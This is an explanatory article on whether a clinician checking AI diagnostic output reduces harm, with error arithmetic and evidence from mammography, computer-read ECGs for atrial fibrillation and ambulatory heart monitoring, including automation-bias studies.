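# Does a clinician's check limit the harm from AI diagnostic errors? Assistive and autonomous diagnosis compared

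## The argument for keeping a clinician between the AI and the patient

Computers have helped read medical tests for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the range of tests they can handle. Software now interprets tests such as electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and electroencephalograms, or EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). Hospitals can use it in two ways. In assistive use, the AI marks, ranks or suggests something, and a clinician makes the diagnosis. In autonomous diagnosis, the AI's result is the diagnosis, and no clinician reads the case.

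Assistive use is considered safer than autonomous use because a clinician can catch an error before it reaches the patient. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) says that keeping a human in the loop for every decision is intended to provide this safeguard, but that little evidence supports it. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician as the "final filter" and warns that clinicians do not always review AI output well or consistently.

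Suppose an AI tool misses a small tumour on a woman's screening mammogram. If the tool works alone, she gets a normal result and isn't checked again until her next screening, or until she feels a lump. If a radiologist also reads the images, the radiologist may see the tumour despite the tool's error and call her back.

A clinician's check can add errors as well as remove them. For example, a radiologist may mistake a tumour that the tool has marked for a harmless shadow, and clear a patient whom the tool alone would have called back. The case for assistive use therefore depends on how many errors the check removes and how many it adds.

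### Ways of using the AI

Assistive tools vary widely in how much they leave the clinician to check. Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks a region of an image and leaves the radiologist to judge it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) distinguishes CADe devices by when the marks appear. A "second reader" device shows them only after the clinician has finished an ordinary reading, so the clinician has at least formed an opinion first. A concurrent device makes them available throughout the reading.

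Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) adds a degree of suspicion to the mark, such as a score or lesion category. The US rule for this software, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, leaves diagnosis and treatment decisions to the clinical user. Almost all modern AI for breast imaging works at the CADx level, according to Vara, a company that sells it.

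Triage software sorts cases. FDA's *Product Classification* limits the term to software that moves urgent images up the queue and passes on nothing else from its analysis. A clinician still reads every image, so if the AI misses a finding, the patient waits longer. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites one simulation in which such sorting cut the average reporting delay for critical chest X-ray findings from 11.2 to 2.7 days, and another in which the longest waits could grow unless the hospital built in safeguards. Outside the FDA's category, people also use "triage" for sorting that decides who reads a case, or whether anyone does. Sorting that decides whether anyone reads a case is autonomous diagnosis.

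"Second reader" has a different meaning in breast screening programmes where two radiologists read each mammogram. There the AI can be one of the two readers. In one design, which researchers simulated on more than 280,000 examinations, the AI's reading counts only when it agrees with the first radiologist's, and a second radiologist reads the rest. In another, the AI reads after both radiologists have finished, and all it can do is send a case they cleared to an arbitrator. If the AI misses a cancer in this second design, the patient gets the same result as she would have from the two radiologists alone, provided they did not read less carefully because they knew the AI would check afterwards.

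No clinician checks an autonomous AI report. The FDA cleared an autonomous tool for diabetic eye disease in 2018, and the European Union cleared one for chest X-rays, ChestLink, in 2022 (The Verge, *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*). Two years before the European clearance, the main American radiology bodies had written that autonomous AI was not ready for clinical use. ChestLink reports only the images it classifies as normal and sends the others to a radiologist. Vara's certificate for reporting mammograms, which the company says is the first of its kind, has the same limit.

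### Why a check should help

The simplest reason to keep a clinician involved is that they may catch the AI's mistakes. People and software tend to make different ones. Radiologists get tired and distracted. Jia and colleagues note that software can be misled by image noise a person would not notice, but can also detect signs of cancer too small for the eye to see. If the clinician and the AI make mistakes on different patients, each can catch the other's.

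How often clinicians and AI err on different patients is an empirical question. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) discusses it for large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and gives an invented audit of 1,000 cases. The clinicians err on 95 cases, the model errs on 75, and both err on 15. If the errors were independent, the clinicians, who are wrong 9.5% of the time, would be wrong on about 7 of the model's 75 errors. In the example they are wrong on 15, or 20%, so they miss about twice as many of the model's errors as their overall accuracy would suggest. Such a pattern can arise because the cases that are hard for clinicians are also hard for AI. The paper cites a mammography study in which the lesions that gave radiologists trouble also gave the AI trouble, and a 1986 software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program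 failed together far more often than chance would predict.

The clinician also has information the AI lacks, such as the patient's history, symptoms and other test results. A radiologist who knows that a patient has found a lump will look harder at a scan that the software has cleared. This helps most when the clinician has met the patient or has read the notes. It helps less in mass screening, where most people have no symptoms and the reader has a large number of images to get through.

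A clinician can also order a confirming test before treatment. In screening, the clinic normally recalls a patient with a suspicious image for further assessment, and a doctor can take a closer image or a tissue sample before anyone operates. This protects only against false alarms, because after a miss nobody has a reason to order a test. An autonomous service can offer the same protection by requiring a confirming test after every positive result.

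The last reason is that a clinician who works with the software daily might notice if it starts to fail on a large scale. Software that has worked well may stop working when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see a different group of patients, a problem known as distributional shift, and it can go on producing confident wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes an eye-scan system that read images from one make of machine well and images from another badly.

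Radiologists could plausibly notice a sudden rise in a tool's false alarms, since a flood of senseless marks would annoy them within a day. They would probably not notice a rise in misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year and 30 of them show cancer. If the tool's detection rate drops from 90% to 80%, it misses six of those cancers instead of three. Three extra misses in a year, some of which come to light only years later, would not stand out. Vara uses monitoring software that tracks recalls and cancer detection at each site and returns the site to full radiologist reading when the figures leave set limits. Statistics over many patients seem better for detecting a decline than one reader's impression, and they work for both autonomous and assistive tools.

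### The arithmetic of missed disease

A check could help for these reasons, but whether it does depends on three numbers. Let *s* be the AI's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it identifies. Let *m* be the chance that the clinician also misses a case the AI has missed. Let *d* be the chance that the clinician dismisses a correct flag (a wrongful override).

In autonomous use the AI's misses go straight through, so the share of diseased patients who go undiagnosed is

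1 − *s*

In assistive use a patient can go undiagnosed by two routes. Either the AI misses the disease and the clinician misses it too, or the AI finds it and the clinician waves it away:

(1 − *s*)*m* + *sd*

Assistive use therefore misses fewer patients only when

*sd* < (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*)

A clinician who checks the AI's results can catch cases it missed, but can also dismiss cases it flagged correctly. The check reduces missed diagnoses when the clinician catches more cases than they wrongly dismiss.

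Take 100 patients with the disease and an AI with *s* = 0.90. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | Missed by AI and never rescued | Correct flags dismissed | Total missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Assistive, *m* = 0.15, *d* = 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Assistive, *m* = 0.60, *d* = 0.05 | 6 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| AI clears normals alone, clinician reads the rest, *d* = 0.05 | 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 |

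With an alert clinician who never rejects a correct flag, the check removes 85% of the misses. With a clinician who catches 40% of the AI's misses and wrongly dismisses 5% of its correct flags, the check does slightly worse than no check, even though that clinician does not sound especially careless.

In the bottom row, software reports the normal images by itself. Nobody looks at the cases it clears, so *m* is 1, and the clinician can still reject a correct flag. This arrangement misses the most patients of the four. A developer can reduce the misses by setting the tool to clear only the images it scores as very safe, which raises *s*. At *s* = 0.99, the total falls to just under 6 missed patients, nearly all of them missed because the clinician rejected a correct flag.

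At *s* = 0.90, raising *d* by one percentage point adds 0.9 missed diagnoses per hundred diseased patients, while raising *m* by one point adds 0.1. The effect of *d* is nine times as large because the AI flags nine times as many diseased patients as it misses. At *s* = 0.98 the ratio is 49 to 1, so a clinician checking a more sensitive AI has less room to reject correct flags. If *m* is 0.15, the check does net harm once the clinician rejects more than about 9% of the weaker tool's correct flags, and for the stronger tool the limit is under 2%.

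### False alarms, and what they do to the check

The same reasoning works for people without the disease. Let *q* be the AI's specificity, the share of healthy people whom it clears. Let *a* be the chance that the clinician accepts a false flag, and *b* the chance that the clinician reports disease in a healthy person whom the AI had cleared. Autonomous use gives a false alarm to a share 1 − *q* of healthy people. Assistive use gives one to

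(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*

and comes out ahead when *qb* < (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*). Again with invented numbers, take 100 healthy people and *q* = 0.90. Autonomous use produces 10 false alarms. If the clinician accepts 30% of the false flags and adds an alarm of his or her own in 2% of the cleared cases, assistive use produces 4.8. Raise that 2% to 8% and the figure becomes 10.2.

A clinician brings the same habit of mind to an AI tool's misses and its false alarms, so the two can't be treated separately. According to Knowable Magazine, any test for an uncommon disease produces many false positives because so many of the people tested are healthy, and the physician has to overrule these while still recognising the few correct results. If 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 9 women with cancer and 99 without. The radiologist should reject the 99 false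 flags and keep the 9 correct ones. A *d* of zero is hard to achieve here. The review of human–AI interaction in radiology describes how frequent false alarms can lead to "algorithmic aversion", a mistrust of the tool that can extend to its correct results.

The correction rate, the share of the AI's wrong results that the clinician puts right, is the most direct measure of the safeguard, and researchers have measured it for computer-read electrocardiograms. But a high overall rate can hide missed disease. Among the same thousand women, the AI makes 100 errors, 99 false alarms and one missed cancer. A radiologist who clears 80 of the false alarms but doesn't spot the cancer has a correction rate of 80%, even though the one woman whom the check was supposed to save is still undiagnosed. The rate is therefore informative only when researchers report it separately for misses (where it equals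 1 − *m*) and for false alarms (1 − *a*).

### Automation bias and the unaided clinician

The clinician's *m* and *d* depend partly on the AI, because its output changes how the clinician reads. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine when it suggests something, or flags nothing, even though one's own reading would have been better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, which researchers first observed in fields such as aviation: people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. In the notation above, the first raises *m* and the second raises *a*. Acting on wrong advice can also raise *m*, as when the AI gives a real tumour a low suspicion score.

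Challen and colleagues report that the bias is strongest when a machine labels a case normal, which is the worst time for it because a missed disease sets off no further test. They also describe automation complacency: people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are near the end of a shift. Clinicians may therefore check a more accurate tool less attentively, and the resulting rise in *m* can partly offset a rise in *s*.

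A small experiment from the University of Nottingham measured this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten mammography readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. That puts *m* at about 0.29 when the readers worked alone and 0.61 when they also saw the tool's output, which left the tumour unmarked. The readers were probably experienced, since *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same ten people, gives their median experience as 14 years.

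By contrast, readers did better with the AI on cases where it had raised a false alarm. Their median specificity on these rose from 21% unaided to 39%. With the AI, they therefore had the same correction rate, 39%, on its misses and its false alarms. Only comparison with the unaided readings shows that the AI had made them much worse on the misses and better on the false alarms. The absolute values deserve little trust, because two-thirds of the test cases were cancers, against well under one in thirty in real screening, and every reader did the unaided round first. Still, the 32-point drop on the misses is large for an effect of order, which would more naturally have helped the readers the second time.

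Reading a case before seeing the AI output did little to protect radiologists from its errors in an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The radiologists followed deliberately wrong output in 36.1% of cases when they saw it at the start, and revised a correct first impression to match it in 33.9% of cases when they saw it afterwards.

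A comparison of assistive with autonomous use therefore leaves something out. A hospital that is thinking of buying a tool usually has clinicians already, and its present patients get the unaided clinician. The FDA's guidance likewise treats readings without the device as generally the most relevant comparison. Write *m*₀ and *d*₀ for the chances that an unaided clinician misses the cases the AI would have missed and the cases it would have found. Assistive use then beats the unaided clinician on missed disease when

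*s*(*d*₀ − *d*) > (1 − *s*)(*m* − *m*₀)

The left side is what the clinician gains from correct flags, and the right side is what the clinician loses by relaxing where the AI shows nothing. With the Nottingham values for *m* and an invented value of 0.90 for *s*, the loss is 3.2 patients per hundred. To offset it, the correct flags have to lower the clinician's miss rate on the other ninety patients by about 3.6 percentage points, which a useful tool could well achieve. A clinician with automation bias could therefore still miss fewer patients with the tool than without it, but the tool might miss even fewer if nobody checked it. Distinguishing these situations requires a study with all three arms (AI alone, clinician alone, clinician with AI).

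### How often errors get through, and how much harm they do

These measures count every error equally, regardless of the harm it could do. Jia and colleagues give the example of biopsies from the large bowel, where abnormalities range from minor changes that need no treatment to cancer. A clinician who corrects nine AI errors about minor changes but fails to correct one missed cancer has still corrected 90% of the errors. Dermatologists seem to take severity into account intuitively. In a comparison that Challen and colleagues discuss, they over-diagnosed malignancy in moles that were hard to judge, which lowered their measured accuracy but probably served their patients. Amoei and colleagues suggest that hospitals set a separate, stricter limit on shared errors in cases where a mistake would do serious harm.

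It also matters whether the harm can be reversed. A false alarm in breast screening causes weeks of anxiety, and perhaps a needle biopsy, before most women learn that they don't have cancer. A missed cancer may no longer be curable by the time it is found. If a clinician's check corrects many false alarms but lets a few more cancers go undetected, it changes the kind of harm as well as the amount. Weighing one harm against the other requires a medical and moral judgement that the formula doesn't provide.

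Finally, a software fault can affect patients wherever the software runs, while one radiologist's bad habit affects only that radiologist's patients. The fault may also mostly affect one group. The review of human–AI interaction cites a large study in which chest X-ray models systematically under-diagnosed disease in women and in Black patients. Clinicians at many sites give some protection because each reads independently, but they give less if they have all learned to be less careful when the software flags nothing. Vara says that more than 250,000 screenings a month run on its platform in Germany, a number that would take a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year fifty years to read.

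## Computer-read electrocardiograms and false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation

Doctors have had more than thirty years to get used to checking a computer's diagnosis on an electrocardiogram (ECG). Most ECG machines now print a suggested diagnosis along with the trace, so the doctor can see everything needed to correct a mistake. A clinician's check should therefore be at least as likely to work here as in other kinds of diagnosis.

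Much of the evidence concerns atrial fibrillation. In a normal heartbeat, an electrical signal crosses the heart's two upper chambers, the atria, and appears on the electrocardiogram as a small bump called the P wave. In atrial fibrillation, the signals in the atria are disorganised, so the atria quiver, the P waves disappear and the pulse becomes irregular. Blood can then pool and clot in the atria, and a clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. About 5% of people over 65 have the condition (Mant, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2007, *Accuracy of diagnosing atrial fibrillation on electrocardiogram by primary care practitioners*). According to the review *Revolutionizing electrocardiography*, it usually causes no symptoms until complications such as stroke occur.

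Doctors treat many of these patients with anticoagulants, drugs that make the blood less likely to clot. Anticoagulants lower the risk of stroke substantially, but they also cause bleeding. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) cites a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year. A patient falsely diagnosed with fibrillation takes that risk without the stroke protection that justifies it for patients who have the condition, and may also go through unnecessary tests. A false diagnosis of atrial flutter, a related rhythm in which the atria beat very fast but regularly, carries the same risks because doctors make the same decisions about anticoagulants for both.

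### How the software mistakes other rhythms for fibrillation

Lindow and colleagues knew of no publication that describes in detail how ECG programs recognise fibrillation, but they think the programs probably look for absent or chaotic P waves together with uneven gaps between heartbeats. Premature beats also produce uneven gaps, and they accounted for about half of the false diagnoses in the group's Swedish study. A person can often tell premature beats from fibrillation by finding small P waves before most of the beats, but this was hard on some of the Swedish traces.

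Movement also causes errors. One patient in the study moved the left leg during the recording, and the program mistook the resulting ripples for flutter waves. An attentive reader could have caught the error because the ripples were missing from lead I, which compares the two arms and takes no signal from the leg. The program wrongly labelled 27 patients with flutter, 12 of whom had an ordinary heart rhythm.

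Among the patients wrongly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, six had second-degree heart block, in which some signals from the atria fail to reach the lower chambers, and one had ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers and can be dangerous. Each of these errors was both a false positive for fibrillation and a false negative for another condition, so a doctor who only removed the fibrillation diagnosis would have left the other condition undiagnosed.

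### From 988 computer diagnoses to 12 wrongly treated patients

The 31 primary care centres of Region Kronoberg, in southern Sweden, store their ECGs in one database. For each adult patient, Lindow and colleagues selected the first ECG from January to June 2016 that the software had labelled "atrial fibrillation" or "atrial flutter". Two experienced readers reviewed all of these ECGs, and a specialist in heart rhythm also read the ones with a wrong label. The researchers then searched the patients' records for how the primary care doctor had interpreted each wrong result and what had happened next.

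| Step | Patients |
|---|---|
| Computer diagnosis of fibrillation or flutter | 988 |
| Diagnosis wrong on expert re-reading | 89 |
| Wrong, with the doctor's own reading on record | 77 |
| Doctor corrected the computer | 41 |
| Doctor accepted the computer's diagnosis | 36 |
| Wrongly started on an anticoagulant | 12 |
| Major bleeding found in the records of those 12 | 0 |

The software was right 91% of the time, though much less often for atrial flutter (66%) than for atrial fibrillation (93%). The doctors corrected 53% of the software's errors in cases where their readings survive. Their readings are missing for another 12 patients, so the true figure could be between 46% and 60%.

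The primary care doctors' correction rate without help may be even lower than 53%. In nine cases they consulted a cardiologist, and all nine consultations produced the right diagnosis. If all nine are among the 41 corrections, doctors relying on their own reading corrected 32 of 68 errors, or 47%.

The doctors had little besides the trace to go on. About half of the wrongly labelled patients had come for a routine appointment, such as one for high blood pressure or diabetes, and only 3% had come because of palpitations. Real atrial fibrillation often causes no symptoms, so the fact that a patient felt well was not a strong reason to doubt the printout.

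Besides the anticoagulants, the wrong diagnoses led to ten referrals to an emergency department, nine further heart tests and one referral for cardioversion, a procedure to restore a normal rhythm. None of the 12 patients had major bleeding, but this is weak evidence that the treatment was safe. At the bleeding rates above, 12 people taking anticoagulants for a year would have about half a major bleed in total, so zero was the most likely number. The region has about 200,000 inhabitants. If its figures held for a country of ten million, doctors there would wrongly start about 1,200 people a year on anticoagulants, and those people would have roughly 35 to 50 major bleeds in a year of treatment. This projection is crude because it rests on 12 patients and one computer program, but it shows how a harm that is rare in a small study can add up across a country.

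### If every computer result had stood

The doctors' check seems to have prevented about half of the wrongful treatment. One in three patients whose doctors accepted the computer's diagnosis received an anticoagulant. At that rate, about 26 patients would have received one if the centres had accepted all 77 wrong results, instead of 12. This estimate assumes that the patients whose diagnosis the doctors corrected were as suitable for anticoagulants as the others, which the study doesn't show.

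The study also covers only false positives. The researchers selected ECGs on which the software had diagnosed fibrillation or flutter, so they could not count the patients whose fibrillation it had missed. About 12,000 other patients had an ECG in the same six months, and nobody re-read those ECGs for the study.

The researchers also did not check how often the doctors rejected a correct diagnosis. The software was right about 899 patients. If the doctors had rejected a hypothetical 5% of those diagnoses, about 45 people with real fibrillation or flutter would have lost their diagnosis, slightly more than the 41 whom the doctors saved from a false one. In terms of the earlier formula, the study measures how often clinicians accept a false flag, but not their effect on missed disease.

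Mant and colleagues recorded ECGs from 2,595 people aged 65 or over in central England and had software, general practitioners (GPs) and cardiologists read them separately. The software missed 36 of 215 cases of atrial fibrillation, including ten in which it gave no rhythm diagnosis. The GPs did not see the software's results, so their readings show what a second reader could add. The table uses the study's counts for the full ECGs that GPs read, with 99 readings of ECGs with fibrillation and 1,355 of ECGs without. The last row is a further calculation from the same counts.

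| Whose reading decides | Fibrillation missed, of 99 | False diagnoses, of 1,355 |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 16 | 10 |
| GP alone | 20 | 114 |
| Positive if either reports fibrillation | 8 | 121 |
| Positive only if both report it | 28 | 3 |

The GPs found half of the cases that the software had missed, but they also made 111 false diagnoses that the software had not. If they had looked only at the software's positive results and kept those they agreed with, false diagnoses would have fallen from 10 to 3, but missed cases would have risen from 16 to 28. Neither arrangement is plainly better than the software alone. The choice depends on how one weighs a stroke that treatment might have prevented against a bleed that treatment caused.

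These GPs read about a hundred traces in a batch, without the patient's symptoms or the computer's statement, and might have done better in their own surgeries. Still, they came from practices that had volunteered for a screening trial. Individual GPs' sensitivity ranged from 50% to 100%, and two of them outperformed the software. The two cardiologists disagreed about fibrillation on only seven of the ECGs. Some doctors clearly have the skill to check the computer, but many of those who do the checking in primary care lack it.

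### Hospital doctors corrected more of the errors

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, examined 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients that a computer had read as showing atrial fibrillation. The software was wrong on 442 of the ECGs, from 382 patients. The doctors who had ordered the tests failed to correct the error for 92 of those patients (24%). They corrected a larger share of errors than in Kronoberg, but the software made more mistakes, and the harm was still considerable. Inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the rhythm, was given to 39 patients, and 90 had unnecessary tests.

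Bae, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, also counted missed cases, which Lindow's and Bogun's studies could not. Two cardiologists re-read 10,279 ECGs and found more cases of fibrillation that the software had labelled as something else (119) than false diagnoses of fibrillation (98). The software was more likely to miss fibrillation when the heart was beating fast or the atria's electrical activity was faint.

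Only 17 of the 217 errors in Bae's study (7.8%) went uncorrected. Lindow and colleagues give the study's correction rate as 85%, which would match Bae's figures if they counted only false diagnoses and most of the 17 uncorrected errors were false diagnoses. Some corrections came from the computer, because Bae's group also counted an error as corrected when a repeat ECG produced the right computer diagnosis. Some patients had inappropriate tests or treatment, but none came to serious harm.

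Specialist training probably explains some of the gap between hospitals and primary care, and knowing the patient may also explain some. Anh, Krishnan and Bogun (2006), in *Accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation by cardiologists in the setting of incorrect computer analysis*, found that cardiologists corrected 94% of wrong computer readings when they were the primary readers, and 72% when they were over-reading. A primary reader can ask about symptoms, look for an older ECG or record a new one, whereas an over-reader often has many traces to read and little other information.

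Background information alone does not seem to explain a gap of 22 points. In *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation*, senior medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) read ECGs of abnormal rhythms with and without a short account of the patient. The account raised their scores by only 3 percentage points. Reading a short account is a weak substitute for having met the patient, but the over-reading cardiologists may also have looked less carefully because they assumed someone else had already checked.

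### How the printed diagnosis changes the reading

Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues in which 30 internal medicine residents each read two equally difficult sets of ECGs, one with the computer's interpretation and one without. The residents were in two groups, which had the computer's help on opposite sets. Two cardiologists judged which of the computer's interpretations were correct. When the computer was right, the residents read 68% of the ECGs correctly with its help and 53% without. When it was wrong, they read 48% correctly with its interpretation and 57% without.

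The printed interpretation raised residents' accuracy by 15 points when it was right and lowered it by 9 when it was wrong. On those figures, it improves average accuracy as long as the computer is right more than about 38% of the time, and ECG software is generally right far more often than that. But the patients whom the computer misreads, the ones the clinician's check was supposed to protect, get a worse reading than they would have had from a resident working without the computer.

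Primary care doctors were easier to mislead in an older experiment. Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, gave forty of them ten written cases with ECGs, and gave half of the doctors the computer's reports as well. Those with reports agreed more often with the original clinical diagnosis and spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG. Two of the reports gave the wrong heart rhythm. Of the doctors who received reports, about five (24%) corrected one of these errors and about two (10%) corrected the other. The time saved may be part of the reason, since a doctor who trusts the report has less reason to study the trace.

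Novotny, Bond and colleagues tested deliberately wrong suggestions on a larger scale in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*. Thirty junior doctors each read 100 ECGs, once with no suggestion and once with one suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. Those training in cardiology accepted 30.7% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 42.3% for those training in other specialties, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rejected 10% to 12% of the correct suggestions. Real software is wrong less than half the time, so doctors in practice probably reject fewer correct results and may well accept more wrong ones.

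In a final round the doctors chose from four suggestions, one of which was always correct, and they did better than with no suggestion. The researchers think that seeing several possible diagnoses keeps a reader from fixing on the first. That is plausible, but choosing from a list that includes the right answer is easier than interpreting a real ECG, and all the doctors took this round last.

What doctors say about ECG software seems inconsistent with these results. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a 2025 interview study, most clinicians said they distrusted it, and several had learned early in their training to ignore it. A general distrust of computers may not help much when a particular printout looks reasonable.

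A doctor can also read the ECG correctly and still act on the computer's error. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents read the same ECG after a brief case presentation, and some copies included a false computer report of acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The false report did not significantly change how the residents read the ECG, but 30% of those who had it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked artery, compared with 10% of the others. The study used a single ECG in a classroom and did not concern fibrillation. If the effect is general, a correction rate based on doctors' written readings overstates how well patients are protected.

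### A wrong diagnosis stays in the record

A false diagnosis that a doctor accepts can persist after the appointment. In Bogun and colleagues' study, 43 patients left with a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation based on a misread ECG. That diagnosis is very hard to disprove. Paroxysmal fibrillation comes and goes, so a normal ECG the next month doesn't rule it out, and the next doctor will probably read the diagnosis in the record without looking up the original trace. Lindow and colleagues likewise warn that such a label tends to "stick" and to affect later treatment. Of their 12 wrongly treated patients, five received a correct diagnosis at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service. The records show no such correction for the other seven.

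They propose a second check at that service. Every patient in Sweden who starts an anticoagulant goes to one, so a doctor there with strong ECG skills could re-read the ECG that led to the prescription. The idea is promising because the doctor would read only the ECGs of patients about to start treatment, a small fraction of the nearly 16,000 that Kronoberg's centres recorded in six months, and the check would come when a mistake is about to do its most serious harm.

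The specialist's check would not catch every error. If the specialist did only as well as the over-reading cardiologists in the 2006 study, three of the 12 patients would still have received the wrong drug. Two-thirds of the patients whose doctors accepted the false diagnosis never started an anticoagulant, so they would keep that diagnosis. Like any confirming test, the check would also not find missed cases of atrial fibrillation.

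### Newer software

The programs in the Swedish and hospital studies are now obsolete, but some current machines make similar mistakes. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) compared one modern device's output with expert readings for 526 patients and found that the device misread about 39% of the ECGs. That figure includes errors of every kind, some of them minor. For example, the device wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation in a 78-year-old man with a slight conduction delay and missed it in a 70-year-old woman who had it.

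Deep-learning programs, which learn from large numbers of labelled ECGs, may do better. The December 2025 review *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* reports that these programs had higher sensitivity and specificity than human readers in the comparisons it collected. In one comparison, the human experts found only about 71% of fibrillation and flutter. A clinician who checked the program's results with that sensitivity could overrule many correct diagnoses.

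The advantage does not appear in every study. *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms* tested an AI platform on 8,528 short recordings, and cardiologists confirmed 78% of its diagnoses of atrial fibrillation. By that measure the platform did worse than the 2016 software in Kronoberg, although a single lead provides much less information than twelve leads.

Newer figures on how often doctors correct the computer's errors are harder to find than newer figures on its accuracy. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, studied how often doctors changed the automated reports on 159,630 ECGs from 2011 to 2023. This doesn't show what share of errors the doctors corrected, because an unchanged report may be correct or may contain an error the doctor missed.

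Smartwatches have brought the problem back to primary care. In *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, from June 2026, 196 doctors recognised 74% of the recordings with fibrillation. The odds that a doctor would misread the fibrillation were 32 times as high when the automated reading was wrong. The doctors may have followed the reading, or the recordings may have been too blurred for either the doctors or the software to read correctly. Neither confidence nor years of experience made a difference. Doctors who often saw smartwatch ECGs had about half the odds of a mistake.

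## Long heart recordings in which the clinician sees only what the AI selects

A standard ECG covers about ten seconds, so a doctor checking the computer's reading can see everything the computer analysed. But ten seconds is too short to catch many rhythm disorders that come and go, so doctors send some patients home with an ambulatory ECG, a small recorder worn for days or weeks. Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025), in *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, report that a week of recording finds atrial fibrillation in 9% to 10% of patients, and that the first day or two reveals less than half of the paroxysmal (intermittent) cases.

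### From a million heartbeats to a few strips

The heart beats 80,000 to 100,000 times a day, so a two-week recording contains more than a million beats. A physician reading ten beats a second without a break would need over 30 hours to read it all. Instead, software labels the beats, a technician checks the labels, and the physician receives a report with a selection of short strips.

Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, describe how technicians at one testing facility went through each recording, verified every event the software had detected, and inspected the moments when the patient had reported symptoms. Tools that plotted the heart rate over time and grouped beats of similar shape let them cover a recording without studying a million beats one at a time.

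Some services show technicians less. In *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, a screening trial run from Oxford, deep-learning software from iRhythm analysed the recordings, and the company's technicians reviewed the software's candidate findings. The Oxford team did not re-read them.

Whether a technician or software selects the strips, the physician can correct only errors that are visible in the report. If a strip labelled as atrial fibrillation has clear P waves, the physician can reject the label. But if the selection missed an episode, the report contains no strip of it and gives no reason to look for one. In the earlier notation, *m* is 1 for every arrhythmia (abnormal heart rhythm) that the selection leaves out. A physician may order another recording if the patient keeps fainting, but when fibrillation causes no symptoms, the physician has no such warning.

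### Reporting without a technician

The Polish company Medicalgorithmics developed DeepRhythmAI to select the strips without a technician and send them directly to the physician. The AI assists the physician with those strips but diagnoses the rest of the recording autonomously. Suppose it selects ten 30-second strips from two weeks. The physician sees five minutes out of 336 hours, and the AI alone has decided that the rest contains nothing important, much as other software clears normal scans without a radiologist. A hospital could truthfully say that a physician confirms every arrhythmia it diagnoses, even if physicians had not checked every recording.

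Johnson and colleagues tested the AI on recordings from 14,606 patients whom American clinics had monitored between 2016 and 2019, for an average of 14 days each. A total of 167 technicians had originally analysed these recordings with older software. The researchers ran DeepRhythmAI on the same recordings, none of which it had seen in training. They were mainly interested in five "critical" arrhythmias:

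- atrial fibrillation lasting at least 30 seconds
- supraventricular tachycardia, another fast rhythm that starts above the lower chambers, lasting at least 30 seconds
- ventricular tachycardia lasting at least ten seconds
- a pause of at least 3.5 seconds between beats
- third-degree heart block, in which no signals from the atria reach the lower chambers.

Experts could not re-read all 211,010 days of recording, so a script searched the recordings in random order for events that the AI, the technician or both had reported. It extracted strips showing 5,235 of these events, 2,236 of them critical. Seventeen panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, then labelled every beat on the strips without knowing what the AI or the technician had reported. The researchers counted a miss only when the AI or the technician had overlooked every episode of an arrhythmia in the patient's whole recording.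 This rule is sensible because finding five episodes out of seven still leads to the diagnosis.

| Per 1,000 patients | Technicians | DeepRhythmAI |
|---|---|---|
| Critical arrhythmias missed | 44.3 | 3.2 |
| Critical arrhythmias correctly reported | 182 | 226 |
| Critical arrhythmias falsely reported | 38 | 91 |
| Atrial fibrillation missed | 12.0 | 1.1 |
| Atrial fibrillation falsely reported | 14.3 | 26.7 |

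The totals for correct and false reports are sums of the study's figures for the five arrhythmias.

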